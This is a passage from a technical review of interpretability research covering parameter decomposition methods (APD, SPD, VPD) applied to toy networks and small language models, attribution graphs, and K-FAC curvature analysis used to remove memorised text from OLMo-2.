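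uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

The minimality penalty gives no reason to separate them if they are never in use together. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits in eight groups, where each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. They also saw signs of the problem in practice, in subcomponents that did two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of their input. For a batch of N tokens, let s_c be the sum of g_cᵖ over the batch. The frequency penalty is

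(1/N) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on eight tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its contribution to the sum is 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. If it contains two circuits that each matter on a different four of those tokens, splitting it lowers this to 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6. But if both halves are needed on all eight tokens, splitting doubles the penalty to 50.7. The penalty therefore falls when a split separates jobs that occur on different inputs, and rises when it divides a single job. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mainly by trial and error, but they also justify the logarithm by arguing that an error in a frequently used part affects more outputs, so describing that part accurately enough takes more bits.

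The symmetries that make raw weights misleading have little effect on these tests. If we rescale a ReLU neuron's weights, we can rescale the subcomponents to match. Every mask then has the same effect as before, because masks remove a fraction of a subcomponent rather than a fixed amount. The penalty on the remainder depends on the scale of the weights, but it matters little once the remainder is close to zero.

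VPD also added an explicit method for grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms. It looks for groups that give a short description of what each input uses, where the description gets longer with each group named and with the total rank of those groups. Two subcomponents that are always needed together, like the halves of the identity matrix, have a shorter description as one group. If one of them is often needed alone, merging them adds unnecessary rank to the description. The method compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it on their language model, because most single subcomponents were already interpretable.

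### Does sparse use identify real mechanisms?

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions, and the one that uses the fewest parts per input may not match how the network works. Filan raised a version of this worry with Sharkey by imagining APD applied to a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving. Treating them as one part reduces the number of active parts without adding to total complexity, so APD might merge them.

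Sharkey replied that the answer depends on what counts as the car's output. If all that matters is getting from one place to another, and the driver ignores the speedometer, then removing the speedometer changes nothing, so it is not part of the mechanism. Sharkey also agreed that the inputs have to include situations that tell the mechanisms apart. This reply accepts much of the objection, because a decomposition depends on which inputs are used. If two mechanisms always operate together on those inputs, the method has no basis for separating them.

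Redundancy causes a related problem. Suppose either of two parts is enough to produce the right output, and having both makes no difference. The subset requirement then holds whether only the first part or only the second counts as needed. The requirements don't determine which account is correct, although the network contains both parts.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) propose limiting the choice by tying each part to a feature in the activations. In their method, the same number measures how active a feature is and determines whether its part of the weight matrix is switched on. They train the parts to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the network's final output. In one test on a language model with about two billion parameters, they found that VPD's subcomponents were no more interpretable than chance and that their own were much more interpretable.

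However, Cao and colleagues leave out the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. They report that adding these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Without them, the method doesn't rule out the five-part version of the identity matrix. This version reproduces the matrix's output exactly whenever one feature is active, and each part has a clear meaning. Parts easier to interpret may therefore better describe the features that pass through a matrix than the operation the matrix performs.

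It's also unclear whether a network has one correct decomposition. Sharkey told Filan he was undecided. In a toy network, the designer's account seems correct, but perhaps only because it is shorter than the alternatives. On that view, parameter decomposition is a search for the best description of a network by a chosen standard, and its value depends on whether the description predicts the effects of changing the weights.

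### How many mechanisms fit in the weights?

Theoretical work by Bushnaq and Mendel found that the number of parameters limits how many mechanisms a network can implement. Braun and colleagues cite this work to reject the idea that a network can store more mechanisms than it has parameters, which one might expect if superposition lets it store more features than it has dimensions. If a network could do this, the same weights would serve several mechanisms at once, and parts that add up to the weights could not represent them all.

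The pentagon network stays within this limit. Its matrix W has ten entries, more than enough for five independent parts, even though the features share two dimensions. The inserted identity matrix has only four entries, too few for five independent operations, one for each feature. A network can therefore use superposition to have more features than dimensions without having more mechanisms than parameters. The limit leaves plenty of room in large matrices, since one with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has more than two million entries.

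Not every matrix splits into as many parts as there are features. In the pentagon network, the first use of W does because its inputs are independent of one another, and the second does because the ReLU removes the interference. The inserted identity matrix doesn't, because its five inputs overlap in a plane and no nonlinear function comes between it and the transpose of W. Treating it as one operation is reasonable, but that description leaves out the individual features that pass through it.

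### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun and colleagues also tested APD on a network that has to compute more functions than it has neurons. The network receives 100 numbers and has to return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ, but it has only 50 ReLU neurons, so it spreads each function over several of them. APD found about 100 parts, one for each function, and each part covered weights both into and out of the neurons.

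SPD gave a different result for the same kind of network. It also split the input weights into 100 subcomponents, but it split the output weights into 50 that were all used together, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right and that APD's was wrong because k was poorly chosen. They point out that SPD's parts match each neuron's role in the original network more closely. The experiment was meant to test the method against known mechanisms, but they had not been sure beforehand what the right result for the output weights was.

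SPD's result also depends on its settings. When the importance penalty was too strong, SPD split the output weights into roughly one piece per function, much as APD had done. This decomposition reproduced the network's outputs poorly and its importances fell well below 1, so in this case researchers could have spotted that it was bad without knowing the correct one.

The agreement about the input weights is weaker evidence than it seems. Each of the 100 numbers enters along its own random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and 100 such directions are linearly independent. Rank-one parts can therefore read each number without interference, whatever the neurons do next. Braun and colleagues called the task "compressed computation" because they were unsure whether the network relied on its inputs being sparse, as computation in superposition does. Jai Bhagat and colleagues later argued,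 in a post that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, that the network is probably not doing computation in superposition. If they are right, success on this network is only weak evidence that parameter decomposition can solve the problem it was meant to solve.

### How much worst-case robustness is enough?

Requiring the output to stay nearly the same under every possible removal would reject some good decompositions. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, at random. Their sum is usually about 0.1 in either direction, which the network can tolerate. But a search for the worst case can remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, which raises the total to about 0.5. A decomposition could then pass the test only by counting many of these circuits as needed, although the network hardly uses them.

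Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid this by making the search use the same r for a whole batch of text when they evaluate a decomposition. The search then can't fit r to the noise in a single example, but it can still find faults that affect many inputs. The result still depends on how long the search runs. Their decomposition of a small language model holds up fairly well against 20 steps of search but fails completely at 160.

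They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they suggest judging it by the removals people would actually make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter for biology, and the model should then behave normally on other subjects. That removal is very unlikely to match the noise on any particular input. This standard is sensible for editing a model but less helpful for explaining it completely, because a decomposition can meet the standard and still leave out small effects that combine in rare cases.

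### What counts as simple?

Rank is a convenient measure of simplicity, but it depends on how a network arranges its computation. A mechanism spread over two layers can have a higher total rank than one that does the same job in a single layer, so APD favours single-layer mechanisms. Low rank also does not guarantee that a mechanism has a single purpose, as with the circuits that share a direction. VPD's frequency penalty fixes this second problem, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect there may be others they have not noticed.

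A deeper problem is that the weights used on an input can have a short description even when the computation does not. Two inputs might need the same number of subcomponents, but the subcomponents might act separately on one input and combine in complicated ways at the neurons' nonlinear functions on the other. VPD penalizes both cases equally. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Braun and colleagues speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient could provide one, since it might not depend on how a mechanism is divided between layers.

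## What has parameter decomposition found in language models?

In spring 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose the attention and MLP weights of an entire language model, a first for this kind of method. The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, six attention heads per layer, and a residual stream of width 768. It was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The team did not decompose the embedding and unembedding weights, which make up more than half of the parameters.

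VPD started with 38,912 rank-one subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices and ended up using 9,972 of them. On average, about 205 of these, or 2.1%, have an importance above zero at a given token position. Layer 1 uses only 848 subcomponents, compared with 3,709 in layer 0 and 3,472 in layer 3.

### How well do the parts reproduce the model?

If the importances are right, the model should work almost as well with only its important subcomponents as with all its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss under several kinds of mask, always leaving out the small part of the weights that the subcomponents do not cover.

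| Subcomponents present | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, each scaled by a random number between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
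| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which that model had reached the same loss. Loss falls more and more slowly during training, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training. A rise from 2.71 to 2.84 is equivalent to losing 73% of the compute.

The loss of 2.72 shows only that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights. A harder test is to keep only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, which leaves a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The equivalent figure was 10% when a sparse autoencoder replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Comparing the two figures assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

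The decomposition does much worse when a search chooses which unimportant subcomponents to remove. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the searches of 160 and 320 steps make the predictions worse than uniform guessing, even though they remove only subcomponents that VPD had labelled unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness, but they think a decomposition could be much more robust than this one.

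### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually treat the attention head as the unit of analysis. VPD instead stacks the query matrices of all six heads in a layer and decomposes them together, and it does the same for the keys. A query subcomponent therefore reads one direction v from the residual stream and writes a vector u that has a section for each head. In any one head, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k:

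score(i, j) = (1/√d) Σ (v_q · xᵢ)(u_qᵀ R(j − i) u_k)(v_k · xⱼ)

Here u_q and u_k are the sections that belong to that head, x is the normalised residual stream, and R(j − i) is the rotation from rotary position encoding. The outer factors depend on the text, while the middle one depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens. The weights therefore determine at what distances each pair attracts attention, except that the usual signs of the outer factors must come from data.

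Several heads in layer 1 attend to the previous token, including one that researchers would normally call a previous-token head because it puts about 60% of its attention there. The layer uses only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. One of the query subcomponents is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one of the key subcomponents on 99.8%. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is large for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

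This is good evidence that the pair causes previous-token attention across the layer, but weaker evidence that the heads share a single mechanism. If each head had its own version and all the versions read the same direction, VPD would store them as one subcomponent, because splitting an always-active subcomponent by head would only raise the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared what information the heads move. The heads mostly seemed to read different parts of the residual stream, but the overlaps were close to those of random matrices.

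The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". This key is important on 16% of tokens. The pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head.

A more selective query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds as strongly to the verb in "he was excited" as to the one in "there is a problem", but it is usually important only when the verb comes after "it", "there" or "here". This is because a query has no effect without a matching key, and the two keys that match this one respond mainly to those three words. The mechanism is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

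### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs to follow a computation through all the layers. The nodes are subcomponents that matter on one prompt, and each connection is an estimate of the direct effect of one node on another. To calculate it, they multiplied the first node's activation and importance by the gradient of the second node's activation, blocking every route through other subcomponents. Even a simple prompt can involve hundreds of subcomponents, so they then pruned the graph to those that matter for a single prediction. To do this, they trained new importances for the existing subcomponents and tested them with random and worst-case masks.

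One of Bushnaq and colleagues' prompts was "< u , v >". After "v", the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The pruned graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. Attention in layers 1 and 2 brings information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", and MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 use it to raise the closing bracket's score. They checked the main steps by removing subcomponents from the full model.

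| Removed from the full model | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Attention outputs in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs in layer 2 | 0.02 |
| Attention outputs in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |
| Main MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Main MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| Both of these MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

In layer 1, the information moves through the general attention to previous tokens and syntax boundaries described above. Layer 2 is more specialised. Its queries match keys on opening brackets and similar symbols, and they respond partly to what layer 1 has delivered, so the two layers work partly in series. Removing the layer 2 outputs raises the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a closing bracket of some kind, but it lacks the information to determine which one is right.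 The exception in layer 3 is a subcomponent whose removal ruins the prediction, probably because it sets the general size of the activations.

An attribution graph shows how strongly one part of the model influenced another on one prompt, but it is not a complete algorithm, because nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The gradients can also be misleading, as they were in APD, when an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token.

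### What small circuits leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned the bracket graph in a simpler way, using the importances as the masks, so subcomponents with an importance of 0 were always absent during the search. This gave a circuit of only 14 subcomponents that predicts the closing bracket correctly on its own. The circuit fails completely under worst-case masks.

The same thing happened with the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Simple pruning left six subcomponents in two paths. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other starts from the verb "lost" and favours pronouns. These six subcomponents alone raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, and they work when "lady" replaces "princess". But worst-case masks reduce the probability to less than 0.0005. Pruning with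 worst-case masks left 150 subcomponents, which still give "her" a probability of 0.443 under such masks.

The six-part circuit does better than the full model because it leaves out the paths that favour other words. The circuit can produce the answer, but it does not explain how the full model does so while those paths are active. Many published circuits come from searches that test a small set of components with everything else switched off or frozen. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects a large share of them. It could also affect the circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers.

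The difference between 158 and 14 probably overstates the problem. The larger bracket graph came from a search that penalized importance half as strongly (0.05 instead of 0.1), which lets more parts remain. Worst-case masks can also make nearly idle parts count as necessary. The layer 1 attention outputs are more direct evidence that the test with simple masks missed a step the full model depends on. Removing them from the full model almost eliminated the correct prediction, but removing them from the 158-part graph under simple masks left the probability of that prediction close to 1.

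### Editing the model by hand

Because each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, it should be possible to change its output without changing which inputs activate it. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the direction that one of these subcomponents writes with the unembedding direction for "o", aiming to make the model produce surprised faces such as ":o".

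They compared this hand edit with low-rank adapters, which are small trained additions to a weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" in the same places while changing other predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but more side effects across the whole dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on both measures.

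The hand edit needs no labelled examples once the decomposition exists. The adapters in this experiment also depended on the decomposition, because their training examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was important. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so they call the example "cherry picked". They also used the first editing method they tried, so a better one may exist.

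### Do repeated runs find the same parts?

If a model has one correct decomposition, runs from different random starts should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues paired the directions in one run with the most similar ones in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. It was lower for whole subcomponents, at 0.28, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Transcoders trained separately on each layer reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached 0.44.

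We would expect some disagreement between runs, because the split of a rank-two mechanism is arbitrary. But grouping the subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32. The runs may have found different mechanisms, or the grouping method may be at fault, since Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. They think many different decompositions could be equally faithful. Another run might therefore divide the bracket circuit differently, even if ablating whole groups of parts gave similar results.

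### Decomposing one behaviour at a time

A full decomposition takes a lot of computing power, much of which goes to behaviour a researcher may not want to study. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of a model that matter for chosen inputs.

The usual method would not work on those inputs alone. In the pentagon network, for example, if only feature 2 ever occurs, nothing determines how the parts should treat the other four. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on the chosen text and general text together. On the chosen text, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output even when a search removes the remainder in the most damaging way. On general text, the remainder stays fully present. Mechanisms that matter only for general text can stay in the remainder, where they add nothing to the loss,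 and the penalty on importance discourages subcomponents from affecting that text unnecessarily.

The first test on the 67-million-parameter model used only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different random starts found similar subcomponents, especially in the directions they read. One decomposition of both prompts together had 77 subcomponents. Of these, 32 matched subcomponents in both of the separate single-prompt decompositions, 18 matched only the numpy one, and 19 matched only the pandas one.

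The full decomposition uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts, while the targeted version has 77. The targeted version can be smaller because it may merge parts that always act together on the chosen text. Its parts therefore summarize what the model does on those two prompts, and they may not be mechanisms the model uses elsewhere.

A larger target was CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 subcomponents for it, using about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents gave outputs fairly close to the original's on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6), but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. Some subcomponents were very specific. For example, one responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it made the model worse only on CSS.

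They also decomposed the two Python prompts in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt suppressed its completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. They then selected two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The swap is stronger evidence than ablation that the subcomponents do what they appear to do, because the training does not reward subcomponents for being swappable. But a short memorised phrase is an easier target than a fact that people can express in many ways.

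Duplicate mechanisms make knowledge harder to erase. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network that learned to copy a number in two separate ways, either of which was enough. The decomposition missed many of the parts involved, because the penalty on importance favours keeping only one of the two. A rough test suggested that the CSS decomposition had also missed some duplicates, but showed no sign of this in the 12-layer model's numpy and pandas decomposition.

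### One matrix in a much larger model

Cao and colleagues' method ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations. They tested it on only one matrix, the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, and compared the result with VPD on the same matrix. They gave a language model five pieces of text, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 57% of the time for their parts and 22% of the time for VPD's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

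Cao and colleagues also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. With their method, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random parts, but with VPD it was only 0.9 times as high. The raw ratios were closer, at 0.053 for their method and 0.020 for VPD, because removing random parts also gave different results in the two decompositions.

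VPD therefore does not yet work well on single matrices deep inside large models. Cao and colleagues suggest that a signal from the final output is too indirect to train parts so far from it. But when they also trained VPD to reproduce the matrix's own output, its score on the odd-one-out test rose only to 24%. A version of their own method equivalent to a transcoder scored 60%, so what they added to the transcoder did not improve interpretability on this matrix.

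Researchers decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for a well-known circuit that chooses between two names. They found parts that correspond to several of the circuit's known steps. Removing one pair of query and key parts largely suppressed the attention pattern that keeps the model from repeating the wrong name.

### Which subcomponents belong together?

VPD groups subcomponents into mechanisms by coactivation, meaning how often they are important at the same time. Another method groups subcomponents that change the model's predictions in similar ways, as measured by the Fisher information. Mayner predicted that the Fisher method would work better but found the opposite, as reported in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated experiment report shared by the AI company Goodfire.

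The main test used 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. A perfect grouping would score 1 and a random one about 0. Coactivation scored 0.99 and the Fisher method −0.01. K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher information that also accounts for each matrix's inputs, scored 0.25. These networks probably favour coactivation, because each known mechanism handles one input feature and its subcomponents should all matter whenever that feature is present. In 27 artificial decompositions where coactivation carried no useful information, the Fisher method scored 0.36 and coactivation about 0.

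Mayner also planned to compare the methods on the 67-million-parameter model, but the text had no document labels, so it was impossible to keep test documents separate. A revised experiment measured how much the model's predictions changed when it ran with only some of its groups of subcomponents. Groups based on coactivation preserved the predictions better than those based on the Fisher information or K-FAC. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the relevant coactivation groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.8 for the K-FAC groups. However, removing coactivation groups also disrupted unrelated text more, so part of their larger effect may come from subcomponents that serve other functions.

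## What does the steepness of the loss in different directions reveal?

The curvature of the loss in a given direction provides an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weights moved slightly in that direction. If the loss would stay almost the same, the network's computation on the data used to measure the loss probably doesn't depend on that direction. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) cites earlier measurements of trained networks, which typically found a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones.

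### Flat directions as clutter

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call this freedom degeneracy and argue that it is a central obstacle to interpreting networks. Part of it comes from the symmetries of the architecture, but they identify three further sources that depend on what a particular network has learned.

The first source is redundancy in a layer's activations. If some combination of them is always zero on the data, the next matrix's weights on that combination can change without affecting the output. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons feeds a layer of 50, and its activations span only 90 dimensions. Each of the 50 neurons then has 10 free directions in its incoming weights, for 500 in total. The second source is on the output side. If later layers are insensitive to some combination of a matrix's outputs,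 small changes to the weights that produce it barely affect the loss.

The third source of free directions is groups of ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs. On the data, each group behaves like a linear layer that switches on and off as a unit, so mixing the neurons' incoming weights leaves the output unchanged as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing. Ten such neurons can have 100 free directions, compared with 10 for unrelated neurons, one from rescaling each neuron.

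A direction that is flat on the training data could still matter on new inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay pushes the weights that multiply unused activations towards zero, so these activations should have little effect in a well-trained network.

They proposed removing the first two kinds of freedom by describing each layer in new coordinates, called the interaction basis. The method drops directions in which the activations never vary and directions that never affect the output. It rescales the rest so that the activations vary equally in all of them, then chooses axes according to their effect on the output. Any invertible linear change to the original coordinates gives the same basis, apart from the signs of the axes and ties between axes with equal effects.

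The proposal worked only on small networks. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. On a modular addition transformer and a small image classifier, it found directions that mattered more to the computation than the directions of greatest variance. On two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, the interactions stayed relatively dense and the directions were no easier to interpret. One likely reason is that a basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. Parameter decomposition, which several of the same researchers developed next, doesn't have this limit.

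### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

The Fisher information for a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 5.6 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces them with two smaller matrices with about 10 million entries in total.

Suppose a weight matrix W receives the activations a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to W is then gaᵀ. The curvature in the direction uvᵀ, a rank-one change that reads v and writes u, is the average

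E[(u · g)²(v · a)²]

K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

E[(u · g)²] E[(v · a)²] = (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv), where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

A describes how the activations vary together, and G does the same for the gradients. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the estimated curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ.

K-FAC's estimate is exact only if the two squared quantities are uncorrelated, which is unlikely for a narrow mechanism. Suppose both equal 1 on the same one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is 0.001, but K-FAC gives 0.000001. K-FAC can therefore make rarely used mechanisms look much flatter than they are.

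### Why memorised text ends up in the flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to look for the weights that language models use to recite training text word for word. They calculated A and G from about 20 million tokens and rewrote each weight matrix as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

This sum is exact, and its parts can be ranked by their curvature λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues edited the model by keeping just enough of the steepest parts to reach a chosen share of the total curvature and setting the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for G and 4 and 1 for A, the four curvatures are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first part has 72% of the total, so an edit that keeps at least 60% removes the other three.

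Earlier studies had linked memorised examples to steep directions, because a small change to the relevant weights can ruin a recitation. Merullo and colleagues expected the opposite when they averaged over many texts. The following made-up numbers, for a model trained on 1,000 texts, show why:

| Direction in parameter space | Curvature on text A | Curvature on text B | Curvature on each other text | Average |
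|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used only to recite text A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Used only to recite text B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Used on every text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The direction used to recite text A is 100 times as steep as the shared direction on that text, but only a tenth as steep on average over all 1,000 texts. This is because the model uses different directions to recite texts A and B. If it recited all 1,000 texts through the same direction, that direction's average curvature would be 100. Averaging dilutes the directions of individual texts. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but "dilute" is more accurate because the Fisher curvature is never negative.

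Some earlier studies measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights. Merullo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant here, but input curvature is a limited sign of memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that in image generators it could show when a model as a whole had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular example were in the training data.

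Merullo and colleagues first tested their prediction without editing the model. They measured activations at the input to the MLP in layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger on memorised text than on other text, while activations along the steepest tenth were 26% stronger on the other text.

### How much recitation the edit removed

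For the main test, Merullo and colleagues collected training passages for which the 7B model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly, and historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
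|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the curvature edit raised the loss by about 0.18 nats. BalancedSubnet is an unlearning method that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. It worked well on passages like those on its list but much less well on the quotations, which were not on the list. The curvature calculation does not need such a list, but Merullo and colleagues did use known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

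In the 1B model, the curvature edit also reduced recitation of the quotations more than BalancedSubnet did, to 28% compared with 57%. But BalancedSubnet had lower perplexity, at 25.4 compared with 26.5.

The last row of the table is a problem for the claim that curvature locates the memorised text. Removing small singular values needs no activations or gradients, and in the 7B model it worked almost as well as the curvature edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the small singular values may line up with flat directions, but they did not test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a vision transformer trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Both edits cut the share of these labels that the model reproduced from 82% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the singular-value edit. Its accuracy on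 new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% after the curvature edit and to 67.8% after the singular-value edit.

### What else the edit damaged

The edit hurt arithmetic and recall of facts much more than most kinds of logical reasoning. These are some of the 7B model's scores:

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
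| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with a source text provided | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |

BalancedSubnet did far less damage to arithmetic and facts, so the curvature edit's broader suppression of quotations had a real cost.

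In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The evidence for better logical reasoning is weaker. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as false, but it makes two errors on the way, grouping the terms wrongly and treating "False or not (True)" as true.

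### Memorised, or only rarely used?

Average curvature measures how widely a direction matters across texts, so low curvature doesn't prove that a direction stores copied text. A general rule that the model uses on one text in a thousand would look as flat as a memorised passage. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the research team's own summary, describes the removed directions as "rarely activated".

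The results on facts support this broader description. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the least common, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking of kinds by frequency is only approximate because it came from a different model's training data.

Arithmetic is harder to explain. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with a general method that depends on precise, narrowly used weights. General methods can be fragile too. For example, the modular addition network would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours if it used only one frequency. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason. Their experiments are good evidence that the edit removes narrowly used weights, including many used for recitation, but not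 that it separates memorised content from rarely needed skills.

This distinction matters for methods that confine new training to flat directions to protect a model's existing abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC this way to edit language models, and *CurvDelta* (2026) uses it to teach models new tasks and to make them unlearn information. If recalling rare facts and doing arithmetic also depend on flat directions, such methods could damage these abilities unless the text used to measure curvature includes enough examples of both.

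### Does the rescaling objection apply?

The objection that rescaling weights can change curvature without changing the function also applies to this edit. In OLMo-2's gated MLP layers, multiplying a neuron's weights in one of the two input matrices by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Suppose G is diagonal, with entries of 4 for one neuron's input weights and 1 for another's. Rescaling the first neuron divides the gradient for its input weights by 10 and their entry in G by 100, to 0.04. An edit that keeps only the steeper direction would keep the first neuron's weights before the rescaling and the second neuron's weights after it.

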